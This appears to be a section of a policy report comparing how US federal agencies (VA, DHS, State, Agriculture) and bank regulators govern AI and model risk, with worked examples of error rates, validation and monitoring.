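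The inspectors' first concern was that VA had not settled which clinical uses were acceptable, and its guidance on VA GPT in clinical settings was still a draft. VA had also rated neither tool high-impact. It did give that label to Ambient AI Scribe, a pilot tool that listens to appointments and drafts the notes, so the Scribe gets testing and monitoring. A doctor who pastes an appointment transcript into VA GPT and asks for a note gets much the same result without those safeguards.

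VA leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines and that users were responsible for what they did with them. The inspectors called the analogy flawed, because a search engine finds existing pages while a chat tool composes new text. After the January memorandum, the department's press secretary gave a different defense, saying that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care (Nextgov/FCW, *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases*, 2026).

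That defense has some merit, and the inspectors reasoned similarly about their own work. They used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and documents, checked the output against the originals, and concluded that this use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. But colleagues had reviewed and evaluated the inspectors' prompts, whereas VA does not evaluate the prompts that clinicians share. Other doctors also rely on clinical notes and cannot tell when a chat tool wrote part of one.

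VA also had no measure of how often the tools made mistakes in clinical work. The inspectors cited an outside study of AI-written clinical notes, in which 1.5% of sentences contained something invented and 44% of those inventions were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. About one sentence in 150 therefore contained a serious error. If those errors were spread evenly, about one in eight 20-sentence notes would contain at least one. The study did not test VA's setup, so VA's own rate could be much higher or lower.

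Monitoring was the weakest part. VHA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. Its patient safety system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspectors found no mention of AI when they searched it. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because the form had no category for AI and staff may classify an incident by what happened to the patient. If a chat tool left an allergy out of a summary, staff would probably report a medication error. In 2025 VHA's National Center for Patient Safety had asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, to add AI to the list of causes, but got no formal decision. The AI chief's team and the institute had not coordinated with the center when they introduced the tools.

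Data quality hardly came up in the review. Neither tool could search the web at the time, so their knowledge was out of date, but VHA has since reported that Copilot Chat can. The exception was that VA had no way to identify records written with AI. Recording where information came from is ordinary data governance, so a data chief might well have spotted this gap before a technology chief did.

One of VA's AI leaders explained this approach to the inspectors by saying that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That is a fair paraphrase of OMB's instructions, which an AI chief from any background would have received.

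The under secretary for health, John Bartrum, replied in May 2026, accepting two of the three recommendations and agreeing in principle with the third, on defining permissible uses. VA promised performance checks before deployment, continued monitoring, training, penalties for inappropriate use and a way to report AI incidents. It aims to do all this by April 2027, a year after OMB's deadline for high-impact AI. VA had already given the patient safety center a seat on an AI subcommittee. Bartrum has since resigned. *John Figueroa Named VA Acting Under Secretary for Health* (Smith, 2026) reports that his acting successor's priorities include adoption of AI Scribe, which could help if clinicians switch to it from the chat tools.

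### Three jobs at Homeland Security

Antoine McCord became the AI chief at DHS in March 2025 and was also its chief information officer. By July 2026 McCord had a third job, as acting director of the Office of Biometric Identity Management, which keeps fingerprint and face records. McCord left in August.

The third job complicates the comparison because running a biometric records office is partly data work. The official who oversaw the department's facial recognition tools also ran one of the offices behind them, which created a conflict of interest.

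The most thorough audit of AI governance at DHS predates McCord. In January 2025 the department's inspector general made 20 recommendations, and DHS agreed with all of them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). DHS had never written a plan to carry out its 2020 AI strategy, and it was unclear when AI systems needed a privacy compliance review. The inspector general also told the technology chief's directorate to ensure that internal AI programs used accurate data. Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* noted that DHS relied on vendors' assessments of their own generative AI tools and did little validation itself.

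In an earlier audit, from February 2024, GAO checked a DHS cybersecurity tool that detects personal information against 11 practices from GAO's accountability framework. DHS had fully carried out four and partly carried out five. It had not started the other two, which were documenting where the tool's data came from and assessing whether the data were reliable. One would expect roughly the opposite from a data office, though this audit covered only one tool.

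### Face scans in the street

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use to identify people. An agent photographs a face or captures fingerprints, and the app returns possible matches from government databases. ICE began using it on 20 May 2025. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of DHS, owns the matching models and gets the technology from the vendor NEC.

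DHS rates the app high-impact. The ICE entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* gives the state of its safeguards in January 2026, eight months after launch:

| Safeguard | Status | What was still unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Security authorization | Complete | – |
| Testing before deployment | In progress | How often the app suggests the wrong person |
| Impact assessment | In progress | Who could be harmed, and how |
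| Independent review | In progress | Whether anyone outside the project found gaps |
| Monitoring | In progress | Whether errors are becoming more common |
| Operator training | In progress | Whether agents can recognize a doubtful match |
| Fail-safe | In progress | What limits the harm when a match is wrong |
| Appeals | In progress | How a misidentified person can contest the result |
| User feedback | In progress | Whether reports of bad matches reach CBP |

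The safeguards were unfinished in January, so they must also have been unfinished when agents first used the app in the field. ICE wrote that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models, though CBP, which has its own entry, may have done more testing. The answer about operator training repeats the answer about monitoring protocols word for word, so whoever filled in the form may not have checked it closely.

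ICE launched the app about seven weeks after OMB replaced its 2024 rules and pushed back the deadline for the minimum practices. An app launched in March 2025, while the 2024 rules still applied, would apparently have needed to follow those practices or have an extension or waiver from the start.

The missing tests matter because the app may use face matching in conditions unlike those it was built for. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, who oppose the app, say in a fact sheet that ICE deployed it while it was still in beta testing and that it relies on CBP systems such as the Traveler Verification Service. That service typically compares a traveler at an airport with photographs of the people booked on a flight. If a matching model wrongly accepted one pair of different faces in a million, checking travelers against 300 passengers would produce a false match for about one traveler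 in 3,300. The app draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). If it searched all of them with the same settings, each scan would produce about 1,200 false matches.

This error rate is invented, and engineers would use stricter settings or search only part of the database. But with stricter settings the app also misses more correct matches, and poor light or a moving face makes both false matches and missed matches more likely. Good results at an airport would therefore be weak evidence of how the app performs in the street.

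Whether agents may scan someone is a separate question from whether the app identifies that person accurately. Bloomberg reported that agents had used the images while detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. The inventory lists the app's purposes as immigration enforcement, authorized investigations and protecting victims. Scanning a protester may or may not be part of an authorized investigation.

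Much of the outside scrutiny has been about data. In a November 2025 letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025), a coalition complained that ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app. In February 2026 DHS OIG (2026) told two senators that it had opened an audit of how securely biometric and personal data are kept. CyberScoop's *DHS privacy probe will focus on biometric tracking by ICE, OBIM* reported that the auditors would concentrate on ICE and the biometric office that McCord later ran. The audit was still open in May, when the White House was proposing to cut the inspector general's budget and staff, according to FedScoop's *ICE to spend $25M on iris recognition technology* (2026).

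These concerns are serious, but they show that auditors can also focus on data rather than model risk. Auditors could confirm that every record is stored safely without learning how often the app identifies the wrong person.

DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment in January. In its inventory, DHS argues that the app helps agents identify people faster when they have little information and would otherwise have to search several systems. DHS has also fixed a related problem. GAO (2023) recommended that ICE check whether investigators who used facial recognition had completed their training, and later recorded the recommendation as implemented.

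### The inventory before and after the deadline

In January DHS listed 46 active AI uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but that officials had decided were not. Another 51 kept the label, a ratio of almost one to one, compared with about one to four across the government. One of the 46 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that the tool only produces addresses in a standard format, and that these are not a principal basis for any decision. That seems doubtful if officers use the addresses to decide which homes to visit.

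The department published a revised inventory in July, three months after OMB's deadline. It had filled in most of the missing entries on safeguards, as FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported. Some other changes were harder to interpret:

- CBP decided that an identity app for travelers was not high-impact after all, gave no reason and erased what it had written about safeguards.
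- ICE moved a license plate reader back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the minimum practices, although the tool had been operating since September 2025.
- ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025.
- ICE retired a model that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond. It had used the model since February 2019.

DHS again did not respond to a request for comment. Some of these changes could be improvements. The Transportation Security Administration raised one tool's classification to high-impact, and OMB asks agencies to retire doubtful models. But the public cannot tell whether ICE retired the absconding model because someone found its scores were wrong or for an unrelated reason.

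DHS had reported much better compliance a little over a year earlier. DHS (2024) reported that 24 of its 29 deployed AI uses affecting rights or safety met the minimum practices in December 2024, and that OMB had approved short extensions for the other five. Eric Hysen, the AI chief at the time, was also the chief information officer. DHS combined the two posts in both periods, so the combination can't explain the difference.

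The 2024 figures may make the department look better than it was, though, because it was reporting on itself. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI surveillance arsenal grows as agency defies courts* quotes an analysis that found failures to follow key civil rights protections that year. It also suggests that the later gaps may have arisen because the civil rights office DHS had relied on for compliance has shrunk severely. It finds that more than 80% of the risk fields in the latest inventory appear empty, but officials were not required to fill in most of those fields because about three-quarters of the active uses did not carry the high-impact label.

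### How far the comparison goes

Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security both neglected testing and monitoring, though neither had a data chief in charge of AI. This counts against the idea that a focus on data is the main cause of such neglect.

These cases do not show that giving AI chiefs a second post is harmless in general, because technology chiefs may have blind spots of their own. VA's leaders thought of a chat tool as a kind of search engine, a natural mistake for people who supply software. At DHS, the only completed safeguard for Mobile Fortify was the security authorization, a routine step for any information chief. Agriculture, which has a joint data and AI chief, had started most of its AI uses without that authorization. Comparing one app with a whole department is weak evidence, but the contrast is consistent with officials finishing the work they know best and leaving model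 testing until later.

The departments also differ in ways unrelated to who runs AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that 45% of VA's uses support health and medical services, while 36% of DHS's support law enforcement. Agriculture and State report only a few high-impact uses. Inspectors and reporters have more reason to examine a hospital or an immigration raid than a farm loan office, so they will find more faults there even if the oversight is equally good. FedScoop noted in April that agencies also vary widely in how readily they apply the high-impact label.

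The evidence on VA is also more limited than it appears. The inspectors studied two chat tools that VA had not labeled high-impact, so their findings provide almost no evidence about the 215 uses that it had given that label, which might be much better managed. There is no good way to compare budgets, although a three-person institute for a national health system suggests that VA, like Agriculture, was short of specialists.

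The two kinds of department are probably easiest to compare through their chatbots. State, with a joint data and AI office, had StateChat independently tested before launch. VA let clinicians use VA GPT with patient records before it had defined acceptable clinical uses or arranged to track errors. The joint office did better on this evidence, but State had extra money for specialists, and its chatbot was meant mainly for office work, where a mistake in a summary is less likely to injure anyone.

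## How US bank regulators treat model risk

US bank regulators have published guidance on validating models since 2000, while federal agencies are still working out who should check a model and what that person may do about a bad one. The guidance doesn't bind federal agencies, but it offers a standard for judging a joint data and AI office by the quality of its checks rather than its job titles.

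US banks worked under the model risk guidance in SR 11-7 for 15 years ("SR" is the Federal Reserve's label for its letters on supervision and regulation). SR 26-2 replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new guidance is shorter and looser, and it leaves out generative AI.

### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7 jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks trusted models that underestimated how closely losses would move together. The regulators themselves cited only "supervisory and industry experience".

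The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that introduced SR 11-7, defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could include expert judgment, as long as the output was quantitative.

The full guidance divided a model into input, processing and reporting, and banks had to validate all three. In the benefit-fraud example, claim records go in, a calculation turns them into scores, and a report shows the scores to investigators. Good data governance would cover the records. It wouldn't reveal that the calculation gives too much weight to a recent change of address, or that investigators read a score of 70 as a 70% chance of fraud when it only ranks one claim above another.

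According to the Federal Reserve, effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. Competence corresponds to the expertise that agencies may lack, while incentives and influence together make up most of independence. The regulators addressed time only through a general instruction to assign appropriate resources. They did not discuss the risk that reviewers might focus on data and neglect the rest of the model, perhaps because a validator who did so would have skipped most of the required work.

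The regulators were wary of relying on a model's users to report its faults, because users seldom object to results that favor them. When a fraud model is saving more money, a benefits manager has little reason to ask how many of the claimants it flagged were honest. Yet OMB encourages agencies to let such a manager accept the risk of a high-impact system.

The regulators also told banks to track overrides, which are cases where staff ignore or reverse a model's output. A high rate often means the model needs revision. An agency could count how often caseworkers pay claims that the model flagged to be held, probably from records it already keeps. A falling rate would be harder to interpret, since the model may have improved or the caseworkers may have stopped checking its output.

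Banks also had to keep an inventory of their models. The regulators suggested that each entry include the model's purpose, its actual use, any restrictions on use, whether it was working properly, who was responsible for it and when validators had last examined it. Listing the restrictions could help auditors catch misuse. For example, if the inventory listed the fraud model as "for choosing files to reread, not for rejecting claims", an auditor could compare that with how managers were using it.

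The regulators generally wanted validators who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in whether it was found valid. On reporting lines, they thought greater separation from the developers gave reviewers better incentives, but they did not insist on separate departments. They wrote that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes". Developers could do some of the validation, provided that an independent party reviewed their work critically and carried out further checks.

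For US bank regulators, one sign that validation had influence was a record of cases where it had led a bank to change a model or how it used one. Outsiders could ask a joint data and AI office for the same kind of record. Homeland Security's unexplained decision to retire its model for predicting absconding, for example, would count only if a reviewer had prompted it.

### What changed in 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on banks' anti-money-laundering models. The OCC's bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a 1997 guide to credit scoring and the handbook its examiners used to inspect model risk.

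| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods | "Complex" quantitative methods; not simple arithmetic or rule-based software |
| What counts as harm | Adverse consequences, including financial loss and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
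| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Significant faults found before first use | No use, or use under very tight limits, until the bank resolves them | Corrective action where warranted |
| Validators | Generally people with no role in building or using the model | People with "sufficient independence" to stay objective |
| Power over a bad model | Control staff should be able to restrict its use | Reviewers need enough standing to bring about change |
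| Inventory | Detailed suggestions for each entry | Enough information to understand the risks |

The regulators reasonably want banks to match their effort to the risk, since a yearly review of a model that forecasts demand for printer paper takes validators away from models used to decide who gets a mortgage. But a bank that wants to save money can now do less and still describe its program as tailored to its risks. OMB similarly replaced a yearly human review of high-impact AI with a "periodic" one in 2025.

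### How the 2026 method works

SR 26-2 builds up the risk of a model in stages:

1. **Inherent risk** comes from the model itself. It rises with complexity and with the number and importance of the assumptions, and it also depends on the quality of the inputs and on constraints on the data.
2. **Exposure** is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions. A bank might measure it by the size of the loan portfolio that the model affects.
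3. **Purpose** is what the model is for. The regulators generally see more risk in models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks.
4. **Materiality** combines exposure and purpose, and it determines how closely the bank should oversee the model.

A model's overall risk depends on both its inherent risk and its materiality. A crude model that sorts internal mail may have high inherent risk and still need little attention, because a mistake wastes only a few minutes of someone's time.

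Banks may deem a model immaterial, but the Federal Reserve suggests that they still identify it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. OMB's rules have no equivalent for the fraud model once an agency has removed it from the high-impact category. If managers began to reject flagged claims automatically, a bank following SR 26-2 would have a reason to notice, because the model's exposure would have jumped even though its inherent risk had not changed. The regulators also advise further analysis before a bank extends a model to a new use.

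US bank regulators want banks to assess risk across models as well as individually, since several models may share the same data or assumptions. If three models at an agency use the same address file, an error in that file can damage all three. A joint data and AI chief is well placed to notice this shared risk, probably more so than three separate model owners.

Banks normally validate a model before first using it, though an urgent need can justify using it sooner if the bank limits or closely monitors it in the meantime. Validation has two components, conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis, and monitoring continues once the model is in use.

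Conceptual soundness concerns whether a model's design makes sense. Suppose the agency trained its fraud model on claims that past investigators had chosen to examine. The model may have learned to predict whom investigators tended to suspect instead of who committed fraud. A data chief might well notice how the claims were selected, because that concerns where the records came from, but recognizing how the selection affects the scores takes some knowledge of models.

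Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what really happened. This can be harder than it sounds. In the following invented example, fraudsters develop a new method by the third year, and the model misses every case of it:

| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Claims flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Flagged claims that were fraudulent | 1,200 | 1,200 |
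| Share of flags that were correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share of fraud caught | 60% | 40% |

An agency that investigates only flagged claims would see the same 60% success rate in both years and conclude that the model was fine. To detect the drift, it would need to investigate some claims that the model had passed. A random sample of 1,000 of these would contain about 8 frauds in the first year and 18 in the third, enough to raise suspicion but not to prove the change. An audit of data quality could miss the drift, because the claim records could be complete and accurate throughout. Someone has to assign investigators to claims that look legitimate, which is hard to justify when the office is short of staff.

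In ongoing monitoring, a bank watches for changes in products, clients, activities, market conditions and the relevance of the data. When a model stops performing as expected, the bank may adjust the model's output, recalibrate the model or rebuild it.

The same principles apply to models that a bank buys. Even if the vendor keeps the code, data or method secret, the regulators consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and check its performance after purchase. In 2011 they were more specific, expecting banks to obtain test results from the vendor, compare the model's results with other sources, check how its output responded to small changes in input, and plan for the vendor ending support. Homeland Security, by contrast, relied on vendors' own assessments of their generative AI tools.

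### Data quality as one input among several

Data questions come up in most parts of SR 26-2, but rarely on their own:

| Part of the work | Data questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | Are the inputs good enough? What is missing? | How complex is the model? What does it assume? |
| Exposure and purpose | – | Which decisions depend on it, and how much? |
| Testing during development | Are the data relevant and of good quality? | Does the model work on cases and periods it has not seen? |
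| Conceptual soundness | Why did the developers choose these data? | Do the method and the developers' judgments make sense? |
| Outcomes analysis | Does the bank have reliable records of what happened? | How far was the model from those outcomes? |
| Monitoring | Are the data still relevant? | Have clients, products or conditions changed? |
| Use | – | Do users know the model's limits? Is anyone using it for something new? |
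| Vendor models | What data did the vendor use? | Does the model suit this bank? |

A data chief who takes on AI therefore starts with useful knowledge for most of these tasks, which supports the case for joint posts. But answering the data questions would not complete any of the tasks, and it would not help determine how much depends on a model or whether staff are misusing it.

Judging by the table, an office focused on data would have good answers in the middle column and few or none in the last. An inspector could check this in a few days by going through an agency's files for one model. Agriculture's inspectors did something similar for eight AI uses, but they were checking high-impact labels rather than models.

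### Whether separate reporting lines matter

In SR 26-2, the regulators put the rigor of a review ahead of organizational structure, which favors a joint data and AI office that reviews models well. But they also warn about conflicts between reporting lines and want effective challenge from people with independence and standing, both of which depend at least partly on structure.

The two positions are compatible if structure matters because it affects rigor. A reviewer who reports to the model's developer may soften the findings, which makes the review less rigorous. On this reading, an organization chart is only indirect evidence of rigor, and an examiner should judge the reviews themselves. The 2011 text was clearer about this, naming separate reporting lines as one possible support for independence but making actions and outcomes the test. Someone who reads only the 2026 sentence could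 easily conclude that reporting lines don't matter.

The regulators also offer no data for their claim about rigor, and neither document compares banks that separated validators from developers with banks that did not. The claim is an informed judgment, and it may be a good one, since examiners have seen many banks.

It may apply less well to agencies, though. A bank that leaves validators in the same department as developers has other protections. Its internal auditors can check whether the validation is rigorous, outside examiners can question it, and a bad lending model will eventually cost the bank money. Agencies have inspectors general and GAO, but those auditors have mostly checked whether plans, inventories and policies exist. An agency that wrongly rejects honest claimants may save money. Because agencies have weaker protections elsewhere, the independence of the first reviewer probably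 matters more for them.

So a joint data and AI office could meet the bank standard without being split. It would need reviewers who understand models, did not build the model under review and can get it changed. The data chief would also have to let them delay a system that the chief had promoted. Agriculture's reliance on testimonials from AI product leads would not meet this standard. The joint post at State may meet part of it, since independent testers examined StateChat before launch, but the public documents do not show whether the testers had the power to block its release.

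### Limits as a standard for agencies

The definition of harm is the most obvious problem. A bank that turns away a good borrower loses the interest on a loan, so the mistake shows up at least faintly in its accounts. But an agency that turns away an honest claimant saves money, so if it copied the 2026 definition, it could record a harmful error as a benefit. The 2011 definition suits public agencies better because it covered adverse consequences of any kind.

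Measures of exposure need to change for the same reason. A model that handles small emergency payments might involve little money but affect a great many people who cannot wait for an appeal. An agency would do better to count the people affected and assess how serious an error would be for each of them. OMB's high-impact category takes roughly this approach.

The regulators state that failing to follow SR 26-2 will not by itself lead to "supervisory criticism", though they can still act when poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. OMB's written rules for agencies are stricter, because agencies must shut down high-impact AI that fails the minimum practices. Banks may still face more pressure in practice, since examiners visit and ask questions.

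American Banker's opinion article notes that GAO concluded SR 11-7, though issued as guidance, was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. The article argues that banks had to treat the guidance as binding whatever regulators called it, and that examiners will keep expecting similar answers under SR 26-2. If that is right, the promise about supervisory criticism may change less than it seems to. In October 2026, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat raised the opposite concern, urging regulators to scrap a wider set of policies that make it harder to criticize banks because those policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

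### The argument over leaving out generative AI

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but the document still covers other AI. It would cover the fraud-scoring model, but not an assistant that summarizes claims or an agent that can alter records. The exclusion therefore leaves out many of the systems most prone to misbehavior. The regulators add that a bank's own risk management should guide its controls for anything the document doesn't cover.

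Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the decision soon afterward in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (Bowman, 2026). She said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technology might need a different approach. She expects other risk management practices to cover generative and agentic AI in a way that encourages innovation.

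The 2011 text partly supports this argument, because it required a model's output to be quantitative, and a summary of a claim file is prose. But an examiner could reply that a language model produces prose by calculating the probability of each next word. Under the same text, banks were also supposed to put more qualitative methods through "a rigorous control process" even though these were not models. Bowman gave no examples of supervisors going too far, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem was.

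Banks' trade groups had similar complaints. The Bank Policy Institute argued that examiners sometimes applied outdated expectations to AI and made banks hesitant to use it, PYMNTS reported. The American Bankers Association welcomed SR 26-2 because it left room for responsible innovation. Both groups represent banks that would benefit from lighter supervision, but hesitation is harmful if it keeps a bank from using AI to stop fraud.

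Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, makes a more technical defense. In its account, vendors keep updating these systems and users keep finding new tasks for them, so fully validating one before launch is close to impossible and a fixed framework would soon be out of date. Criminals will also not wait for banks to finish validation, so a bank that cannot deploy defensive AI may face more risk.

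This is a good argument against relying on validation before launch, but it is much less persuasive against outcomes analysis or monitoring, which matter more when a system keeps changing. Suppose an assistant invents something in one of every 50 claim summaries. An agency that compared 200 random summaries with the original files each month would find about four errors on average, and would have less than a 2% chance of finding none. If the vendor released a worse version, the count would probably rise within a month or two. The reviewers would need to read claim files carefully, but they would not need to understand how the model works internally.

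American Banker's critical article accepts that the old framework was a poor fit for language models, but objects that the regulators removed it without replacing it. The article warns especially about networks of agents, where each agent's output becomes the next one's input and a single mistake can spread. If five agents work in sequence and each is right 98% of the time, the final result will be right only about 90% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent and no agent corrects another's. Someone who tested each agent separately might approve all five without noticing the lower accuracy of the final result.

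The article overstates SR 11-7's focus on models in isolation. In 2011, regulators told banks to evaluate how a model's results affected other models that used them as inputs, and both versions of the guidance call for attention to risk across models. These principles would have needed adapting for AI agents, but they were a reasonable place to start.

Despite their different tones, the two articles both hold banks responsible for controlling generative AI and expect examiners or auditors to ask about it. They mainly differ on whether banks will do the work without a written standard, and neither shows how banks' checks changed after April. Officials outside the federal agencies are also divided. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general want Congress to bring AI agents under closer control instead of leaving them outside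 the guidance. But Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin issued on 4 November, uses the new federal term for AI and introduces a framework to help OCC examiners assess how banks use it. The OCC wrote the framework mainly for generative and agentic AI, because SR 26-2 already covers other models. AI helped prepare the text, which a human then reviewed and edited, and the OCC plans to update it regularly.

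The framework has 16 components under six headings. Human review and cybersecurity each appear twice:

| Heading | Components |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | Human review; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human review; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
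| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

A data office could readily handle data governance and privacy, and probably much of the documentation. Model risk management, monitoring, testing and independent challenge are separate items, so a bank could not answer an examiner's questions about them by describing its data controls. These items do not each require their own executive, and one capable office could handle several of them, but it could hardly provide independent challenge to its own work.

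*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that before launch a bank may document what a system is for, what it is not for, which data it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must step in. Veterans Affairs had not settled what its chat tools were and were not for when clinicians began using them with patient records.

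The OCC's idea of data governance also goes beyond cataloging what a bank already holds to include data that AI creates, such as prompts, outputs and logs. A hospital that followed this approach would want to know which clinical notes a chat tool had helped to write. Inspectors found that Veterans Affairs could not identify such notes. Good data governance would directly help with model risk here, because reviewers must find AI-written notes before they can measure the errors in them.

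Monitoring covers both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. An AI assistant that summarizes 10,000 patient files and leaves out a dangerous allergy in three of them performs very well on average. A monthly sample of 200 summaries would probably miss all three errors, so a hospital would need a different check, such as comparing every summary with the allergy list.

#### Controls that depend on the consequences

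The OCC advises that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse increase. Technical sophistication matters less than the harm an error could do, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people supervise it. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. SR 26-2 excludes rule-based software, so it would not count the simple agent as a model.

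The same logic applies to human review. A person may have to approve each output before use, or may only monitor the system and intervene when necessary. The right choice depends on factors such as the stakes, whether mistakes can be undone and the number of outputs. An Agriculture official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" for lack of staff, while State's rules called for review of every generative output. Under the OCC's approach, which falls between these positions, an agency could reserve individual approval for decisions such as refusing a loan and use lighter supervision for routine summaries. It would still have to sort its systems correctly, and the earlier evidence suggests that agencies often get this wrong.

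According to Morrison Foerster, the independence of model reviews can also vary with the consequences of the model's use. Less independent review is a sensible way to save money on a drafting assistant, but it would be a bad one for a system that denies people benefits.

#### No separate category for AI risk

The OCC tells examiners to assess how AI adds to or changes the risks that banks already manage, such as credit, compliance and operational risk, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk. Banks also don't have to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept.

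The OCC spreads AI oversight across many existing functions, and data governance is only one of them, so an agency that put all AI oversight in its data office would be doing something quite different. A lending model's errors would concern the people who manage credit risk, and an AI agent's unauthorized payment those who manage operations. The closest equivalent in government would make the benefits program, the security staff, the lawyers and the data office each responsible for part of the risk, with someone checking that together they covered all of it. A joint data and AI chief could do that checking if the other offices accepted their share of the responsibility.

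The framework has the same weakness as SR 26-2, but to a greater degree. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves and says it creates no enforceable standards. Much of it describes what a bank "may" do. The OCC also issued it alone, without the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. Banks will probably still read it closely to learn what an examiner might ask.

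Examiners had begun asking banks about AI before the framework existed. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that regulators were raising AI in routine examinations by June. By October, three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks about advanced models, including whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026). Regulators therefore continued to supervise generative AI despite the footnote in SR 26-2, but the footnote left banks to guess what a good answer would be.

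State regulators have tried to make examiners' questions about AI more predictable. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so these materials may reach more institutions than the OCC's framework does, though many of those banks are small.

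The federal regulators have not yet decided what should replace the old guidance for generative AI. In April the OCC announced that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have issued it. The request would only gather comments, so the agencies probably won't adopt a joint standard for these systems soon.

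## Joint data and AI executives in large companies

Many companies also put data and AI under one executive. The research firm Gartner (2025) found that 70% of the chief data and analytics officers it surveyed were responsible for their company's AI strategy and operating model. In the small federal survey, 30% of data chiefs were also AI chiefs. An AI strategy may have little to do with testing models, so Gartner's figure doesn't show how often data chiefs are accountable for AI failures.

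Banks are the most useful comparison because their regulators expect someone independent to check models, no matter who runs data and AI. If one executive can safely run both wherever such a check exists, agencies could keep their joint data and AI executives and hire independent validators.

### How companies divide the two jobs

Nearly all large companies seem to have a chief data officer. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *The State of AI* (2026) reports that 90% of the nearly 110 Fortune 1000 companies and global brands in industry adviser Randy Bean's 2026 survey had one. The respondents were senior data and AI executives (Werner, 2026, *Survey Finds Corporate AI Adoption Moves From Experimentation to Deployment at Scale*), so companies without a chief data officer were probably less likely to answer.

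Estimates of how many companies have an AI chief vary widely. IBM surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 geographies and found that 76% of organizations had a chief AI officer in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier, People Matters reported. Some of that increase may be relabeling, since a company can gain an AI chief by adding "and AI" to its data chief's title. Someone with both titles would count in both Bean's survey and IBM's, so we can't tell from the two figures how many companies have a joint chief, two separate chiefs or neither.

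An AI chief may also have little say. Futurum Group found that an AI chief was the main decision-maker on AI at 29.4% of the organizations it rated most advanced and 11.5% of the others. The most advanced made up 13.3% of the sample, so the overall share was about 14%. Futurum suggests that dedicated AI governance may matter as much as the choice of model, but organizations that already use AI heavily have more reason to hire an AI chief.

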